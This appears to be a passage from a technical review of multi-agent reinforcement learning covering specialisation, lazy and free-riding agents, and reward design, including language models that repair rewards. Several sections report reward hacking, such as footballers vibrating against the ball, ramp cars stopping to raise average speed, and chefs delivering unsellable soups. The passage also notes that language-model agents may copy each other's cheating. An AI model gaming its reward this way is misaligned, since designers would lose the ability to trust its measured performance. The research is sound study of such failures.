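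The table shows the average advantage of separate networks, with the standard deviation across training runs. The games use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Reward | Goal capture | Tag | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent is enough per task, and the worst task counts | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 3.47 ± 0.23 | 1.76 ± 0.72 |
| One agent is enough per task, and tasks are averaged | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.36 ± 1.44 | 1.18 ± 0.11 |
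| Efforts and tasks are both averaged | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.07 |

The results broadly match the theory. The weakest case is the second reward in tag, where the variation between runs was four times the average gain. Football is a less direct test because the designers added the two-step reward to an ordinary football reward that the theory doesn't cover.

The agents' movements in goal capture help explain the gain. When the worst-served goal determined the reward, agents with a shared network both went to the midpoint between the goals. Agents with separate networks went to different goals and took exaggerated, diverging routes instead of direct ones, because the reward encouraged them to be as different as possible.

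Separate networks can be a disadvantage when agents need to do the same thing. In a game with eight agents and eight tasks, the team earned reward only if everyone chose the same task. The maximum score was 1, and teams with separate networks scored 0.75 less on average than teams with a shared network. Both types of team could reach the same best result, but teams with separate networks took longer to settle on the same task.

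### Searching for rewards that favour specialists

The same study introduces Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search, or HetGPS, which searches for such rewards automatically. It trains one team with separate networks and another with a shared network, and periodically adjusts the reward to widen the gap between their returns. It calculates each adjustment by differentiating through the simulation, so it needs a differentiable simulator.

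In one experiment, HetGPS could vary how strongly each step of the reward calculation favoured high or low inputs. The task score was an average of the agents' efforts, with each effort r weighted in proportion to e^(tr), where t was a parameter HetGPS could vary. For efforts of 1 and 0, the score is 0.5 when t = 0, about 0.88 when t = 2 and about 0.12 when t = −2. The score approaches the highest effort when t is very large and the lowest when t is very negative. A second parameter controlled the weighting in the same way when the task scores were combined.

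In goal capture, HetGPS started with the task score and the team reward both set as plain averages. Over 13 training runs, it moved the task score towards the highest effort and the team reward towards the lowest task score, as the theory predicts. It found the same solution when it started from the opposite arrangement, although that test had only three runs. The search added about 25% to the training time.

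HetGPS searches for a large difference between teams of specialists and teams of identical agents, which doesn't guarantee a useful task. It can widen the gap by making the reward harder for identical agents to earn, even if the specialists don't improve. Designers can use it to study when specialisation helps, but they still have to decide which reward represents the job they want done.

### When identical networks are enough

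Agents that share a network can still take different jobs. Amir and colleagues returned to the goal-capture reward that favours specialists and gave the agents sensors for measuring the distance to nearby teammates. As the sensors' range increased, the advantage of separate networks disappeared, because agents with the same network could detect each other and go to different goals.

Sensor readings can therefore partly replace the identity tags used with parameter sharing. The result also helps to explain why identical policies suited Balch's foraging robots. Robots in different places sensed different objects, so they could collect different ones while following the same rules. In soccer, each robot could sense only whether it was behind the ball, which gave identical robots little basis for choosing between attack and defence.

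### A good division can be hard to reach

Even if a reward favours the right division of labour, agents that change one at a time may not find it. *Adaptive Team Cooperative Co-Evolution for a Multi-Rover Distribution Problem* (Fontbonne, Maudet and Bredeche, 2023) gives an example with four rovers and ten sites. Eight of the sites each earn the team 1 if at least one rover visits. The other two each earn 3, only if at least two rovers visit.

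If each rover takes a different single-visitor site, the team earns 4. Each improvement on that total requires two rovers to move at once. If one rover moves alone to a two-visitor site, the total falls to 3, because the rover gives up its own site and has no partner at the new one. If two rovers move there together, the total rises to 5. When the remaining two move to the other two-visitor site, it reaches the maximum of 6.

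Fontbonne and colleagues vary how many rovers change their policies between tests. Changing one rover makes it easier to tell whether the change helped, but it can't produce improvements that require several rovers to change together. Changing all four can, but a good change by one rover may hide a bad change by another. Their adaptive method learns from the team's scores how many rovers to change at a time, and it selected group sizes that matched the coordination each task required.

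## Why do some team members stop contributing?

Some agents stop contributing because a teammate learned faster, and others because they get more reward for idling than for working. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ.

### The agent that falls behind

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) introduced VDN and described the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns a useful policy first and its teammate then learns to do less, because the teammate's exploration lowers the team reward. In their example, a two-player football team is rewarded for goals. The weaker player's shots turn out worse on average, so that player learns to avoid shooting.

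Suppose two warehouse robots share a narrow corridor, and the team reward is the number of boxes delivered per shift. One robot is still unskilled. When it works, it delivers 1 box but blocks the corridor, which reduces its partner's deliveries by 40%.

| Partner's deliveries when alone | Team total if the novice works | Team total if the novice parks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 |

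While the partner is also a beginner, the novice helps by working. Once the partner can deliver more than 2.5 boxes alone, the novice's attempts lower the team reward, so training makes them rarer. Two skilled robots might take turns in the corridor and deliver 16 boxes, but the novice stays parked and never gets enough practice to become skilled. Difference rewards wouldn't help, because the novice would receive 7 − 10 = −3 for working and 0 for parking.

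Sunehag and colleagues saw this problem in a maze game called Fetch. The team earns a reward of 3 when an agent picks up an item and 5 when an agent brings one back to base. Ideally, one agent goes out while the other returns. In a maze with a single corridor, agents with separate networks still had the lazy-agent problem when they trained with VDN. Agents that shared one network and had identity tags learned the task perfectly.

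Sharing a network helps because training the active agent also changes the idle agent's policy. But sharing caused difficulties in another game, where an apple was worth 10 if one agent ate it and 1 if the other did. Putting a single central learner in charge of both agents isn't a reliable remedy either. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2018) report in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward* that this left one agent idle in several tasks.

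An independent learner receives the team reward even when a teammate it can't see delivers the item, and its learning algorithm may attribute the reward to whatever the agent was doing at the time, including standing still. In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) estimate whether each agent's observations are causally related to the team reward, and penalise agents for which they find no relation. They report that this improved the behaviour of lazy agents. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) found that teams of language models can have idle members too.

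### When idling is the best reply

Agents can free-ride even when learning hasn't failed, if they all receive the team reward but each is penalized for its own effort. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents. Each receives 1 if at least one of them works, and any agent that works loses 0.4.

| | Partner works | Partner idles |
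|---|---|---|
| Agent works | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Agent idles | 1 | 0 |

An agent does best to idle if its partner works and to work if its partner idles, so one worker and one idler form an equilibrium. The idler does no harm here, because one worker is enough and a second would only add effort. But if partners change, two agents that have both learned to idle can be paired, and they then receive no reward.

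Qu and colleagues found the same pattern in a modified version of Overcooked. The team received a reward of 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot, but each agent lost 0.2 for moving and 2 for colliding. In all 30 training runs with IPPO, one agent avoided moving and relied on its partner. The cause was different in the earlier Overcooked experiment, where the supplier received none of the shaping reward.

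Their remedy is to train each agent to expect that its partner may become less helpful. During training, an artificial opponent takes the partner's place and tries to lower the agent's return, but pays a penalty for departing from the partner's usual behaviour. In the two-agent example, this amounts to valuing an action at

−(1/τ) · ln(average of e^(−τ · reward)),

where τ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose the partner works 90% of the time. Idling earns 0.9 on average, which beats the 0.6 from working. With τ = 5, the value of idling falls to 0.45, while working is still worth 0.6 because its reward doesn't depend on the partner.

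Qu and colleagues prove that enough caution limits free-riding in symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions. If the caution parameter τ exceeds C/δ², where C is a constant for the game, the two agents' average effort costs differ by at most δ in every equilibrium. Halving δ therefore quadruples the threshold for τ.

In Overcooked, both cautious agents contributed. They earned more than the IPPO agents and worked well with partners from other training runs. In a simulated warehouse, cautious agents trained in teams of four delivered more than IPPO agents when the team grew to ten. In a game of tag, they did slightly worse during training but coped better with unfamiliar partners and opponents.

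Agents can also delay their contributions when actions take effort. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* (Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith) studies tasks that need a fixed number of effortful actions before a deadline. An agent that doesn't know what its teammates will do tends to postpone its share. A designer therefore needs to observe whole episodes to tell whether an agent is idle.

### When a good joint action looks bad

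Agents can also stop trying to cooperate because cooperation is poorly rewarded whenever a partner makes a mistake. This is called relative overgeneralisation, and it is why the two movers in the earlier example kept carrying boxes.

Suppose two rescue robots have to lift a beam. Each can lift it level, lift it unevenly or stay still. The table gives the team reward, which both robots receive:

| | Partner lifts level | Partner lifts unevenly | Partner stays still | Average with a random partner |
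|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift level | 10 | −20 | −1 | −3.7 |
| Lift unevenly | −20 | −20 | −1 | −13.7 |
| Stay still | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.7 |

As with the piano, the safe choice looks best while the partner acts at random. It still looks best once both robots have settled on staying still, so more experience of the same kind only reinforces the poor choice. If both then choose a random action one time in ten, lifting level earns −1.3 on average and staying still earns −0.07.

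Sunehag and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Claus and Boutilier in which independent Q-learners couldn't distinguish a teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment, and failed even in a game with two agents and three actions each.

The remedy for free-riding can make this problem worse. Suppose the partner has learned to lift level 95% of the time and lifts unevenly otherwise. Lifting level now earns 8.5 on average, but the cautious formula with τ = 5 gives it a value of about −19, compared with −1 for staying still. These robots need more optimism about their partners and free-riders need less, so a designer should find out why an agent is idle before choosing a remedy.

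### Rewarding agents for having an effect

*Lazy Agents* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) proposed rewarding agents for influencing the world around them. Its method, LAIES, divides the state into an internal part, roughly the agents themselves, and an external part, such as the ball or the opposing units. An agent is fully lazy if its actions have no causal effect on the external state, and a team is fully lazy if its joint actions have none.

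LAIES trains a network to predict the next external state from the current state, the history and the agents' actions. It measures an agent's influence as the squared difference between the prediction for the action the agent took and the average prediction for all the other actions it could have taken. LAIES adds one reward to encourage individual influence and another to encourage the team's joint influence.

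Suppose an agent beside a ball can kick it 4 metres, turn or wait, and the ball moves only if the agent kicks it. The kick has an influence of (4 − 0)² = 16. Waiting has an influence of (0 − 2)² = 4, because the other two actions would move the ball 2 metres on average. An agent too far away to reach the ball scores 0 whatever it does. An agent can therefore score above 0 on this measure by standing where it could move the ball, even if it never does.

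Liu, Pu and colleagues report that LAIES outperformed the best existing methods in sparse-reward versions of two standard benchmarks, StarCraft battles and simulated football. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) later tested LAIES on StarCraft battles where the team earned reward only for eliminating every enemy. LAIES did better than every other method that didn't use a language model, but it depended on a hand-made description of the important parts of the state. The study's own method, which used a language model to identify important states, did better still.

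Agents could exploit a reward for influence through pointless activity. In the football example, kicking the ball back and forth earns 16 each time, and an own goal can earn as much as a good pass. These risks follow from how influence is measured, not from experimental results. Whether agents would gain from the exploit depends on the size of the added reward and on how often useful actions also have large effects. LAIES's good results suggest that influence and success often coincided in these games.

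The definition can also misclassify useful agents as lazy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that laziness may involve more than having no external effect. A search drone that checks an empty cell changes neither the target nor the terrain, so it counts as fully lazy even though it has helped narrow the search. The designer could include the team's map in the external state, but agents would then earn reward for changing the map, which is close to a coverage reward.

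### Using individual rewards as a guide

Individual rewards can get an idle agent to act but can also stop it from cooperating. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested both possibilities in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

In one task, four agents had to find two landmarks, and at least two agents had to reach a landmark together to discover it. Each agent's individual reward depended on its distance to the nearest undiscovered landmark. For example, an agent 0.1 from one landmark and 1.5 from the other is penalized 0.1 per step until the team discovers the nearby landmark, and 1.5 per step after that. The agents tended to stay where they were after the first discovery, and most of the methods that learned anything useful found only one landmark.

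In another task, three agents had to reach a tiny landmark at the same time. Their individual rewards encouraged them to approach it and avoid collisions, but the agents were larger than the landmark, so they couldn't complete the task without colliding. Agents trained only on the individual reward became less successful later in training.

Wang and colleagues' method, IRAT, trains two policies for each agent. The individual policy collects experience and learns from frequent individual rewards. The team policy learns from the same experience to increase the team reward. Early in training, IRAT pulls the team policy towards the individual one, so it picks up useful skills. Later, IRAT pulls the individual policy towards the team one, so the agent collects experience more relevant to the team's goal. After training, each agent uses only its team policy.

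IRAT earned the highest team reward in both landmark tasks. It also did best in a chase where the individual rewards were helpful but didn't reflect the requirement that at least two predators catch the same prey. Adding the individual and team rewards together did worse there than using the individual rewards alone.

In simulated football, Wang and colleagues gave players individual rewards for good positioning, shooting, passing and keeping the ball. The team reward was 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise. Their method, IRAT, reached an average of six goals per game within 5 million training steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. Players trained only on the team reward reached the same level near the end of the 50-million-step run. Those trained only on individual rewards did well at first, but scored fewer goals after about 15 million steps. Players didn't learn to rely on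 passing under any method, despite the passing rewards, because dribbling into the box and shooting was enough to beat the scripted opponents.

*Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) reports a more recent test, in which three soldiers fought a StarCraft battle with a true reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. An extra reward for damage gave the soldiers no reason to protect themselves. The paper's method, MATE, trains a separate policy for each reward, plus a controller that learns from wins and losses which policy to use at each step.

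Only MATE and IRAT consistently won close to 100% of battles. Agents rewarded for damage alone, or for damage and winning added together, won about half. A reward for winning alone was too sparse to learn from. This is good evidence for keeping the two goals separate during training, although it comes from a single small battle scenario.

### A shorter horizon for shaping rewards

Another way to limit the influence of a shaping reward is to discount it more heavily than the task reward. In their simulated-football study, Liu and colleagues gave each type of reward its own weight αⱼ and discount factor γⱼ, so that an agent's return was

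Σⱼ αⱼ · Σₜ γⱼᵗ · rⱼ,ₜ.

Suppose a player can earn 0.01 per step for running towards the ball, or 1 for a goal 200 steps away. If both rewards have a discount factor of 0.999, chasing the ball for a full 900-step match is worth about 5.9, and the goal is worth 0.82. If the chasing reward has a discount factor of 0.9 instead, chasing is worth only 0.1. The player still gets immediate guidance on reaching the ball, but has less reason to keep chasing it for the whole match.

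Liu and colleagues tuned these settings by training a population of 32 agents and periodically replacing the settings of weaker agents with modified copies of those of stronger ones. The reward for running to the ball evolved towards a lower weight and a discount factor with a short horizon. The discount factors for scoring, conceding and moving the ball towards the goal evolved towards longer horizons.

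The players' behaviour also changed during training. At first, both teammates crowded around the ball, so both were active but one added little. Later, they spread out and made more long passes. Many parts of the training changed at once, so these changes can't all be attributed to separate discounting. In a comparison that isolated its effect more closely, agents trained with separate discounting reached a fixed performance level in 15 billion steps instead of 35 billion, but their final performance against the evaluation teams was worse. They still had the highest rating in a tournament among all the trained agents.

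### Idle, or in reserve?

An agent that does little may still be useful as a reserve. To find out, a designer can remove it or replace it with an agent that acts at random, keep the teammates' policies fixed, and compare task returns over many episodes. Neither comparison is enough by itself, as the parked warehouse robot shows. Suppose a random robot does no better than the novice, and a trained robot can join the partner without any change in the partner's policy:

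| Second robot | Boxes delivered |
|---|---|
| Parked | 10 |
| Removed | 10 |
| Acting at random | 7 |
| Trained to share the corridor | 16 |

Removing the parked robot shows that it adds nothing. The team gets 3 more boxes with it than with a random robot only because it stays out of the way. Replacing it with a trained robot shows how much the team is losing.

A trained replacement can also help identify why the agent is idle. In the warehouse, working well would raise the parked robot's own reward from 10 to 16, so the robot has failed to learn. In Qu and colleagues' two-agent example, an idler that starts working lowers its own reward from 1 to 0.6, so it is free-riding. In the beam example, a robot that starts lifting level by itself lowers the reward from 0 to −1, and the team benefits only if both robots change.

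A reserve may make no difference until something goes wrong. Suppose two drones search while a third waits at base, and the team succeeds in 80% of missions. In one mission out of ten, a searching drone breaks down. The team then still succeeds 80% of the time with the reserve, but only 50% without it. Across all missions, removing the reserve lowers the success rate only from 80% to 77%. The designer would need about 3,400 missions with the reserve and 3,400 without it for that difference to be three times its standard error. If the designer disables a searching drone in every test, about 40 of each are enough.

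## How do teams earn bonuses without doing the task?

An idle agent is fairly easy to notice in a recording, but agents that collect a bonus without doing the task look busy, and their training reward goes up. The designer may discover the problem only by checking the task return.

An early example is the football player from the start of this report, which keeps touching the ball for a bonus instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell recounted it in their 1999 paper on potential-based shaping, and Parr (2024) writes in the lecture slides *Shaping* that the player "vibrates" against the ball.

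Making the bonus for touching the ball smaller doesn't necessarily stop a team from collecting it instead of trying to score. Suppose a goal earns 1 and each touch earns 0.005. A player that stays by the ball and touches it 200 times in a match earns as much from those touches as from a goal.

| Player | Goals per match | Touches | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays by the ball | 0 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Tries to score, skilled | 2 | 20 | 2.1 |
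| Tries to score, beginner | 0.1 | 20 | 0.2 |

Scoring is still the best policy, but a beginner earns five times as much by vibrating, and then it gets little practice at scoring. (A potential-based reward would remove the profit from this loop.)

A reward can also fail because it measures the wrong average. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars joining a highway from a ramp. One learned policy controlled the autonomous cars, and the other cars followed a model of human driving. The aim was to shorten commutes, but the training reward was the average speed of all the cars. Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while those with larger networks learned to stop the autonomous cars on the ramp.

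Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other nine travel at 25, and the average speed rises to 22.5, so stopping earns more. Over one kilometre, merging gives every car a commute of 50 seconds. Stopping cuts that to 40 seconds for nine cars, but if the tenth takes ten minutes, the average commute is 96 seconds. A stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, but every extra second of waiting raises the average commute.

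These cars weren't separate learners, but a team reward based on an average can also rise when one member stops working and gets out of the way. Pan and colleagues also cite a 2020 multi-agent hide-and-seek experiment in which the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly because there was no penalty for leaving the play area.

Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in four simulations. Five of them led to worse results on the true objective, and in four of those cases performance dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size. In most cases, the faulty reward and the true objective were strongly correlated, so a designer who checks that the two agree on ordinary behaviour can still miss a loophole.

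### Soups that nobody ordered

Urgun and Gungor found a loophole in Overcooked's built-in shaping, in the kitchen where a counter separates the supplier from the cook. In the version they used, chefs can start cooking before a recipe is complete. Picking up any cooked soup earns a bonus of 5, although only three-onion soups earn the delivery reward.

Five pairs of chefs trained with this shaping delivered 407 soups in 150 recorded episodes, about 2.7 per episode. All of the soups were invalid, and 386 contained a single onion. The chefs earned nothing for delivering them, but delivery presumably freed the cook's hands for the next soup.

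The values of the rewards suggest why the chefs learned this. The chefs split the delivery reward equally, but each keeps the bonuses for its own actions. Leaving out the bonus for dishes, the cook earns:

| | One-onion soup | Three-onion soup |
|---|---|---|
| Putting onions in the pot | 3 | 9 |
| Picking up the soup | 5 | 5 |
| Half of the delivery reward | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 8 | 24 |
| Total per onion | 8 | 8 |

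The loophole is easier to find than the task, because the cook gets its first reward of 8 after the supplier has passed a single onion. A valid soup requires three onions, and the supplier earns nothing for passing any of them until the pair makes a valid delivery. The loophole isn't clearly more rewarding, since each onion is worth the same to the cook either way, and one valid soup needs only one dish while three invalid soups need three. The pair seems to be in much the same position as the beginner at soccer.

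### Repairing the reward

Urgun and Gungor had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, revise the reward with the help of a diagnostic test. The test takes a recorded state and replays it twice in the simulator. In one replay an agent performs an action while its partner stays still, and in the other both stay still. The difference between the agent's rewards in the two replays is

gap = reward for acting − reward for staying still.

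The gap should be positive for useful actions, such as starting to cook a complete recipe, and negative for invalid ones. Under the built-in shaping, the gap was +5 for picking up an unsellable soup, which gave the chefs an immediate reason to do it, and 0 for starting an incomplete recipe, which gave them no immediate reason to avoid it.

The language model revised the reward in two rounds and trained one pair of chefs with each version:

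| Reward | Gap for starting an invalid soup | Gap for picking one up | Task return | Invalid soups per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in shaping | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Penalties for invalid events | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Shared credit for placing ingredients | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| The same, with the pickup gap corrected | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
| The same, with credit for the supplier when a chef collects a valid soup | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

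Penalties removed the loophole, but the chefs then made no soup because nothing guided them towards the right behaviour. Performance improved greatly when the supplier received part of the credit for useful ingredients in the pot. That version also added a small penalty for holding a dish too early and halved the cooking penalty, so the shared credit may not account for the whole improvement.

The last two steps are harder to interpret because each result comes from a single training run. The language model's search kept the version that scored 128.7. When Urgun and Gungor trained five new pairs with that version, the average return was 87.2, with a standard deviation of 27.4 between runs. Such a drop is normal when a search picks the highest of several noisy scores. The difference between 111.3 and 128.7 is smaller than that standard deviation, so we can't conclude from the table that crediting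 the supplier at pickup helped.

Urgun and Gungor acknowledge that the gap measures an immediate preference, and that a different action may be best in the long run. For instance, if the only pot contains a bad soup, a chef may have to pick the soup up before the pair can cook a good one. A large penalty for picking it up could leave the pot blocked.

### The same rewards, paid to someone else

The hand-made reward in this study keeps the built-in bonuses, including the 5 for any cooked soup, and splits them equally between the chefs. Chefs trained with it still delivered 1.2 invalid soups per episode, but they made enough valid ones to average a return of 65.6. The chefs therefore learned to cooperate when they shared the credit, even with the loophole open, but not when the loophole was closed and the credit was not shared.

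The return fell to 0.4 when only the acting chef received the bonuses in the hand-made reward, or the ingredient credit in the repaired one. The drop was 65.2 for the hand-made reward (95% interval 40.9 to 91.6) and 67.7 for the repaired one (52.5 to 83.6). Urgun and Gungor calculated these intervals by resampling the five training runs. The intervals are wide, but both are far from zero, which makes this the study's clearest result. For the repaired reward, they also replayed all 120,000 steps of the final evaluation to confirm that the total shaping hadn't changed.

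The test on the repaired reward also shows how much the scores vary. The average score fell by 67.7 to 0.4, so it was about 68 before the change. In the main comparison, the same reward averaged 87.2 with a different set of five random seeds. This difference of about 19 is nearly as large as the repaired reward's advantage over the hand-made one, 87.2 against 65.6.

### Walking towards the wrong food

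The foraging game in the same study has a different problem. Two agents must collect three items of food on a 10 × 10 grid, and both must be beside an item to load it. The hand-made reward gives each agent the discounted change in its distance to the nearest food. Because this reward is potential-based, agents can't profit by walking back and forth, but it can still send them in the wrong directions.

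Suppose one food item is 2 steps from the first agent and 6 from the second, another is 6 from the first and 2 from the second, and a third lies between the agents, 3 steps from each. The agents should meet at the third item. But each earns a shaping reward for walking outwards to its nearest food, where it has to wait because its partner has done the same on the other side.

To detect this, the diagnostic uses the distance

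D = the minimum, over all items of food, of the distance from the farther agent to that item.

In the example, D is 3 because of the item in the middle. If both agents take one step outwards, D rises to 4, although each agent is now closer to some food. The hand-made reward averaged +0.056 on recorded moves of this kind, where an agent approached its own nearest food and D increased, but only +0.031 on moves that reduced D. The language model's revised reward averaged −0.010 on the first kind of move and +0.086 on the second. With the revised reward, five new pairs averaged a normalised return of 0.882 and collected all the food in 75% of episodes, compared with 0.664 and 43% for the hand-made reward.

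### Does the diagnostic help the language model?

Urgun and Gungor compared three ways of having the same language model design a reward. In the simplest, adapted from the earlier Eureka method, the model received the source code and training statistics in a single prompt and returned a new reward program. In the other two, it worked as an agent that could inspect files, run its own analyses and test drafts in short training runs. Only one of the two agents had the diagnostic and instructions to look for bad incentives. All three searches had the same maximum training budget.

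The table gives the mean task return and standard deviation over five new training runs. In the second kitchen, the chefs work in separate areas with two pots between them.

| Reward | Divided kitchen | Kitchen with two shared pots | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 65.6 ± 32.7 | 194.8 ± 113.0 | 0.664 ± 0.215 |
| Model with a single prompt | 65.1 ± 15.4 | 345.3 ± 25.8 | 0.742 ± 0.330 |
| Agent without the diagnostic | 37.3 ± 36.2 | 372.1 ± 33.2 | 0.747 ± 0.212 |
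| Agent with the diagnostic | 87.2 ± 27.4 | 380.4 ± 37.6 | 0.882 ± 0.069 |

The diagnostic condition has the highest mean in every column, but its lead is convincing in only some comparisons. The lead is negligible in the kitchen with two pots, because the agent without the diagnostic still found the recipe problem and added reward terms for valid and invalid cooking. In the divided kitchen, the 95% interval for the diagnostic condition's advantage is 5.9 to 93.9 over the agent without the diagnostic and −8.8 to 50.3 over the hand-made reward. Comparing the two agents in that kitchen is fairer than comparing either with the single-prompt search, which started from the hand-made reward while both agents started from the built-in one.

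The differences narrowed when Urgun and Gungor doubled the training in the divided kitchen. Teams trained with the repaired reward reached a score of 168.0, and those trained with the single-prompt reward reached 163.1. The agent without the diagnostic averaged 101.9, largely because two of its five runs scored almost nothing. The intervals for the repaired reward's advantage over each of the three alternatives now included zero. The repaired reward still had the highest average score over the course of training, 88.5, compared with 75.9 for the single-prompt reward. It seems to have helped mainly by making learning faster and more reliable.

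Each search ran only once per condition, with one language model and two-agent games. Repeating a search could produce a better or worse reward, and five training runs with the chosen reward can't measure that variation. People also designed a separate diagnostic for each game, so they had to know in advance which actions were invalid or what a shared target was. The results are decent evidence that a language model repairs a reward more reliably when somebody tells it where to look, but weaker evidence about loopholes that nobody has thought of.

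### Letting the model choose what to investigate

In a later study, *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) tested whether one reward can work in several settings. Without a ready-made diagnostic, a language model examined source code, recordings and trained policies, wrote its own analyses and tested draft reward programs in full training runs. It developed one program for several kitchens and another for several StarCraft-style battles. Urgun then froze each program and used it to train new teams in settings the model hadn't seen.

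In eight recorded episodes from a kitchen with two pots, the model found that the chefs never used the second pot, which a summary of returns wouldn't have revealed. The model then wrote a reward that took account of demand, measured routes around walls and partly shared the credit for production. Chefs trained with this reward used both pots, and average deliveries in the recordings rose from nine to twelve.

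A team trained with one draft reward for battles between five allies and six enemies won only 22 of 256 battles. The model examined the recordings, including occasions when units could have fired but didn't. It then removed the penalty that each unit received for its own losses, kept a shared reward for preserving the team, and revised the terms for attack, evasion and the end of the battle. The next team won 238 of 256. The first draft may have failed because a unit that loses reward when it dies can keep more by letting others fight. But the model changed several terms at once and trained only one team with each draft, so that explanation remains a guess.

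Urgun compared the finished program with two more restricted searches, in battles that the model hadn't seen during design. One gave the model standard reports on returns, losses and learning curves. The other, again inspired by Eureka, gave it feedback on the best reward from the previous round. The table shows average win rates over ten training runs.

| Reward | 10 marines against 11 | Random teams of 10 | Mean | Model calls during the search |
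|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 27.3% | 74.6% | 51.0% | None |
| Feedback on the previous best | 87.6% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 18 |
| Standard reports | 91.2% | 77.1% | 84.2% | 18 |
| Free investigation | 96.1% | 83.6% | 89.9% | 155 |

All three generated rewards did far better than the built-in reward against the larger team of marines. Against random teams, the reward from the second row did worse than the built-in reward, so a reward that works in one battle can be harmful in another. Free investigation did best in both comparisons but used more than eight times as many model calls. As in the earlier study, each search ran only once, so the lead of 5.7 points over standard reports could partly reflect luck. Urgun had also examined one of the two test battles in pilot experiments.

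In two unseen kitchens, the frozen program raised task returns by 58% and 53% over the built-in shaping. One was the divided kitchen, where the built-in shaping is a weak baseline because it rewards only the acting chef.

A fixed diagnostic can still be useful even though free investigation succeeded. The standard reports contained general training statistics, while the earlier diagnostic measured the specific incentives that had caused trouble. Both studies chose among candidate rewards by task return alone. This keeps the search from picking a reward because agents can collect a lot of it, but the designer needs a task score they can measure and trust.

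The earlier methods Urgun reviews differ in the evidence they give the model. Text2Reward uses descriptions of the environment and human feedback. PCRD, which designs rewards for platoons of vehicles, has the model answer a fixed set of questions about the code and examine training curves. ARBO, the closest to Urgun's method, lets the model inspect source code and past scores, but not recordings of what the agents did. An unused pot or repeated one-onion soups are much easier to spot in a recording than in a score.

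### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge situations instead of writing reward code. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, ask a model to compare the situation before and after an agent's move, from that agent's point of view. They train a network to give each situation a score σ that agrees with these rankings, and the agent receives

rᵢ = σᵢ(after) − σᵢ(before).

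Asking the model the same question several times reduces the effect of inconsistent answers. If 9 out of 10 answers favor the later situation, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the answers split evenly, the difference is 0 and the agent gets no reward. Repetition doesn't correct an error that appears in every answer.

Separate rankings matter when one agent makes a good move and another makes a bad one, because the two might cancel out in a single ranking of the team's situation. Lin and colleagues give the example of two agents that must press different switches to open a door. If each agent waits to see which switch its partner chooses, both may keep changing course. The prompt therefore tells the model to assume that the partner will make the best move for the team. Qu and colleagues did the opposite to remedy free-riding, training agents to expect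 less helpful partners.

Lin and colleagues report faster learning and higher returns than existing methods, even with smaller language models that make more ranking errors. However, their reward isn't strictly potential-based, because it leaves out the discount factor and always gives 0 to an agent that stays still. Suppose an agent's score falls by 2 when its partner walks away and rises by 2 when the partner returns. If the agent stays still while the partner leaves and makes a harmless move as the partner returns, it receives 0 and then 2, and it can repeat this the next time. This loophole follows from the formula, but trained agents may never find it.

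*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to simulated eleven-a-side football, where trained players can score well without keeping a sensible formation. The method draws the state of the game as an image and uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to compare it with a sentence such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". The similarity between the image and the sentence is the potential. If it rises from 0.20 to 0.26, the players earn about 0.06, and they lose about as much if it falls back. A larger model uses replays to choose the sentence for each stage of training.

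The final potential is zero, so the players can't earn extra reward by ending a match in an attractive formation. Ma and colleagues report a higher win rate and more human-like play. But the shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so an ugly tactic that wins the most matches by exploiting the simulator remains the best policy. The images can lead players to a different way of winning while they learn, but removing the exploit would require changing the simulator or the task reward.

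## Do teams of language models fail in the same ways?

Language-model agents can also learn from a team reward. Some of their failures are familiar, such as sitting idle while a partner works or collecting bonuses for pointless activity. Others arise because the agents read each other's writing, so one may copy another's cheating or treat its suggestion as an order.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and the agent's history is everything it has read and written so far. Some of the text it writes runs tools or sends messages to teammates. The agents often share one network and differ only in their instructions, their private information and the messages they have read.

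### From one score to a whole team

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four copies of a small language model, with no leader and no assigned roles. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and decides when to write to its teammates and when to read their messages. It can't see their reasoning or the results of their tools. Every agent receives the team reward

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used),

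where S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A success therefore earns between 0.75 and 1. A failure earns 0 however few tokens the team used, because charging for tokens in failed attempts would reward a team for giving up early. Jha and colleagues count the best answer instead of adding up the correct ones, so a team doesn't earn more just by being larger.

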